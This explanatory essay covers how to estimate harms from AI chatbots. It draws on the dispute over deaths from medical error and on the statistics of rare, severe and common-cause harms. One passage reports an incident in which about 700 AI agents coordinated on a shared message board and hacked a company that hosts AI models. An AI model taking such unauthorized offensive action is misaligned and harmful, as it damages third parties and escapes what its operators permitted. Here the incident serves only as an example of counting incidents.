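Some public accounts claim more than the studies they describe. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), cites the Danish study and states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health conditions and suicides. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes a different paper, which draws on existing research. Dupré writes that chatbot use "can be linked to" severe outcomes, but the headline describes chatbots as apparently "causing" them.

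None of these studies gives the second risk for a severe crisis, so the evidence is consistent with chatbots causing many such crises or very few.

### The dispute over deaths from medical error

Medicine had a similar dispute 25 years ago. The US Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), released in late 1999, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans in hospital each year. It based this range on two studies of randomly selected hospital stays, one of more than 30,000 in New York and one of 15,000 in Colorado and Utah. Reviewers in these studies looked for adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness.

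| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events judged preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Product of the three, for 33.6 million admissions | 98,000 | 34,000 |
| Institute's estimate for 1997 | 98,000 | 44,000 |

Multiplying the three New York percentages by the 33.6 million US admissions in 1997 gives the Institute's upper figure. The same calculation for Colorado and Utah gives only 34,000, so the lower figure must come from a different calculation. This one would give the lower figure if about 68% of the fatal events, instead of 53%, had been preventable.

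Because the hospital stays were selected at random, the studies can be used to estimate what share of stays in those states and years had an adverse event, as the reviewers judged it. They do not show that the rest of the country had the same rate in 1997, or that a patient would have survived with better care. *Medicine and Society* (2004) quotes critics from Indiana University's Regenstrief Institute, who objected that neither study was "designed to describe causal relationships". *How many deaths are due to medical error?* adds that the original studies did not define a preventable adverse event, and that nobody had formally tested how reliably reviewers could recognize one. The Institute of Medicine also reported arguments that its figures were too low, for example because the reviewers could find only errors recorded in the patient's record.

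In 2001, the physicians Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer re-examined how many hospital deaths were preventable. Their reviewers studied the records of 111 patients who had died in seven US veterans' hospitals. The reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. These results were similar to those of earlier studies.

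Hayward and Hofer then asked how long the patients would otherwise have lived, and adjusted for differences between reviewers. They estimated that only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived for at least three more months in good cognitive health if they had received optimal care, or about one patient for every 10,000 admissions. KFF Health News cites a press report that put the national total at 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

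Reviewers' mistakes can inflate such estimates in the same way as a classifier's false positives. If 1% of deaths were preventable and reviewers wrongly judged 5% of the others preventable, they would report about 6%. Such mistakes are likely, because reviewers often disagree. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* found a reliability of only 0.2 to 0.3 for judgments of preventability, on a scale where 1 means the choice of reviewer makes no difference.

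In the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001), an expert objected to the prognosis adjustment, saying it was ethically indefensible to discount patients because they would soon have died anyway. The expert also noted that Hayward and Hofer's 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study, and suspected that some of their reviewers unconsciously wanted to show that the problem was smaller than people said.

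Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. An error that shortens a dying patient's life by a week can be counted as one death or as one lost week of life. Similarly, a chatbot that brings on a crisis a month early adds one crisis to that month's count but none to the whole year's.

### When one case outweighs all the others

A total that reflects severity adds up the sizes of the harms instead of counting every harm as 1. Suppose 1,449 of the 1,450 harmful conversations on the invented service each cause a harm of size 1, such as a distressing evening. The remaining one leads to a death, to which the analyst assigns a size of 10,000. The true total is 11,449.

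The company reads a random 1% of conversations and multiplies the harm it finds by 100. In 99 of 100 draws, the sample doesn't include the fatal conversation, and the estimate is about 1,449. In the other draw, that conversation adds 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000, and the estimate is about 1,001,000.

average estimate = 1,449 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,449

As in Basu's elephant example, the estimator is unbiased but its estimates are never close to the true total. Its standard error is about 99,500, almost nine times the true total. The company would usually not notice how large this error is, because a sample without the fatal conversation gives an estimated standard error of only about 380. The usual 95% interval would contain the true total in about one draw in 100. The company would have to read 95% of all conversations to have a 95% chance of including the fatal one.

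If reviewers find no extreme cases among 10,000 conversations, the rule of three limits their number to about 300 in the million. Three hundred cases of size 10,000 would still add 3 million to the total harm. The sample puts no limit on the size of such cases, so any upper limit on the total requires an assumption about how large a single harm can be.

A company can reduce this problem by searching for the worst cases separately. If it learned of every death through a complaint, lawsuit or news report, it could include all the conversations involved and give each a weight of 1. The estimate would then average 11,449, with a standard error of just under 380. This works only if every extreme case is reported. A death that nobody connected with the chatbot would again be missing from 99 samples in 100.

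An analyst can instead assume how quickly larger harms become rarer, much as the forecasts of rare model behaviour extrapolate from test results. The table shows this approach for 1,450 harms with a minimum size of 1.

| Harms at least ten times as large are | Expected total from harms up to size 10,000 | Expected total from harms up to size 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times rarer | 5,900 | 6,200 |
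| 10 times rarer | 13,400 | 20,000 |
| 5 times rarer | 50,500 | 212,000 |

Reviewers can hardly tell these patterns apart from the sample. They typically find 14 or 15 harmful conversations in 10,000, and would expect about 0.7, 1.5 or 2.9 harms of size 10 or more among them, depending on the pattern. Finding two such harms would be unsurprising under any of the three patterns, although the totals in the last column differ by a factor of 34.

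The sizes are also value judgments. If the analyst gave the death in the first example a size of 1,000 instead of 10,000, the true total would be 2,449. Publishing the number of cases at each level of severity would let readers assign their own sizes, but the number of extreme cases would be just as uncertain.

### One incident or many

Harms can also have a common cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated on a shared message board. METR counted about 700 agents that took part. They each count in a tally of misbehaving agents, but together they are only one case in an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

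The distinction matters most when an analyst extends a total to other periods. Suppose two chatbots each cause an average of 1,000 harms a year. The first makes occasional, unrelated mistakes, so its yearly total usually stays within about 60 of the average. The second has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that harms 100,000 people at once, and otherwise causes no harm. In 99 years out of 100, a random sample of its logs would correctly show no harm.

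Reading more conversations from those years would not help the analyst estimate the chance of a faulty update, because each year is a single observation, however many conversations it contains. Three years without a faulty update would still be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
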